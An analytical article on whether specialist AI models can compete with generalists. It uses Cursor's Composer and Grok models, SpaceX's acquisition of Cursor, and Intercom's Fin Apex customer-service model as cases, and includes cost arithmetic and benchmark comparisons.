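Whether the specialist is the better buy depends on what a failed task costs. Fable 5 at medium effort scored 6.6 points higher than Composer 2.5 and cost $7.72 more per task. If the score is the share of tasks solved, each additional solved task costs about $117. A company that pays its engineers $100 an hour should choose Fable for tasks that would take them more than about 70 minutes by hand, and Composer for the rest.

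*The Batch* concluded from Cursor's success that specialist models still have a place, because Cursor only needs a model that solves programmers' problems quickly and cheaply, not a generalist. Cursor was already working on something larger by then.

### Grok 4.5 and the sale to SpaceX

In April 2026, Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes the Grok models. Cursor said a shortage of computing power had held back its training. SpaceX also obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion.

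The two released Grok 4.5 in July. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* calls it the company's first model built for more than software engineering. Composer 2.5 was specialized on purpose, but the team kept the data for Grok 4.5 "deliberately broader", adding science and mathematics tasks, research papers and other professional work. The training also included trillions of tokens of Cursor's data on how programmers and AI agents work with code. Reinforcement learning covered programming and other office work.

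Many of the training tasks had to be hard enough that even frontier models failed at them. Engineers specified a problem and how to check the solution, and large groups of AI agents then built and tested the environment where the model would practise. Cursor says some environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. If AI makes training tasks this much cheaper, a developer can afford to cover more fields, even when practice in one doesn't improve the model in another. Specialists can use the same method, but they have fewer fields to spread the setup cost across.

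Cursor's help page *Grok 4.5* says that the new model is general and also better at coding than Composer. Cursor worked on both models and was well placed to compare them, so this comparison is more informative than most. But Grok 4.5 is larger than Composer and costs more to use, at $2 per million input tokens against $0.50. To measure how much breadth contributed, Cursor would have needed a second model of the same size trained only on code.

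CursorBench can't settle the matter because Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's own code. Cursor disclosed this, said the size of the effect was unclear, and left the score out of its announcement.

Cursor may also have had commercial reasons to train a broader model. SpaceX already sold Grok as a general chatbot, though Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the new version as pitched more at coding and agentic work than at consumers. A joint model that could only program would have been of limited use to SpaceX. Cursor also depended on models from companies that sold rival coding tools and could cut off its access. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14. Two weeks later, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying Cursor, and proposed a cut-off date of November 12. It said it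 couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service.

Cursor (2026) emphasised computing as its reason for joining SpaceX, saying that access to the largest fleet of AI chips in the world would let it build stronger models that were cheaper to run. This fits the view that generalists win because they attract more money. Cursor had a successful specialist, a large private dataset and many paying customers, but still decided that it couldn't get the computing it wanted by itself.

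The later Grok models continued to broaden. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* compares that model with its predecessor and with two rivals. Some of the scores, in percent, were:

| Test | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | 46.3 | 40.4 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.6 | 20.3 | 37.3 | 57.9 |
| Electrical engineering | 64.0 | 53.0 | 39.4 | 56.4 |
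| Legal work | 19.6 | 15.8 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Clinical reasoning | 56.7 | 48.5 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

Grok 4.7 improved on its predecessor in every field, but its larger base model and longer run of reinforcement learning could explain the gains without any transfer between fields. Among the three companies' models, it led by a wide margin in law and came last in medicine. If these selected results hold up in independent tests, a law firm and a hospital might reasonably choose different suppliers, even among generalists.

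### What happened to Composer

Cursor kept its specialist model even after it had a better general one. It described Grok 4.5 and Composer 2.5 as being in different weight classes, promised more releases in the smaller size, and recommended Composer for everyday coding where speed and cost matter most. Composer 2.5 was still on sale after Grok 4.7 came out.

The promise of new small models is harder to confirm. Cursor's *Models & Pricing* lists Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 among the company's own models, but no Composer newer than 2.5. By early November, the menu on Cursor's home page linked to Grok but not to Composer, though a website menu is weak evidence of a company's research plans. On November 30, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor had become Grok Build.

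Composer's remaining advantage is its price. If AI kept getting cheaper at its recent rate and Composer didn't change, general models would close an eightfold price gap in about ten months. A small general model distilled from Grok could also replace Composer. Cursor has so far kept selling Composer, which suggests that a specialist can be worth selling after it has lost the lead in its own field, but the company's newest releases are general models.

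### Intercom's customer-service model

Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions on behalf of other businesses. In March 2026 it introduced Fin Apex, a model it had trained for this work from an open-weight base. The company's advantage is its private record of customer conversations, which developers of general-purpose models can't find on the public web. The record shows what the agent wrote and whether the customer still needed a person afterwards.

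By Intercom's own figures, Apex resolved 73.1% of conversations, compared with 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The company also said Apex was faster and cheaper to run. The two-point difference means about 7% fewer unresolved conversations. At Fin's standard price of $0.99 per resolution, it would bring in almost $20,000 more per million conversations, before any saving on running costs. A company with enough traffic could recover the cost of training that way.

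No outsider has confirmed the figures, and Intercom has an obvious interest in them. Intercom can also count a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help, though some of those customers have given up. A fairer test would include follow-up with customers and instructions tuned by the general models' own developers.

Even if a two-point lead is real, the next general model could erase it unless Intercom keeps retraining on newer base models. Its private data should help, because it grows with every conversation and rivals can't buy it. But such data protects the company that owns it more reliably than it protects a specialist model. Cursor had similar data, and much of it ended up being used to train Grok.
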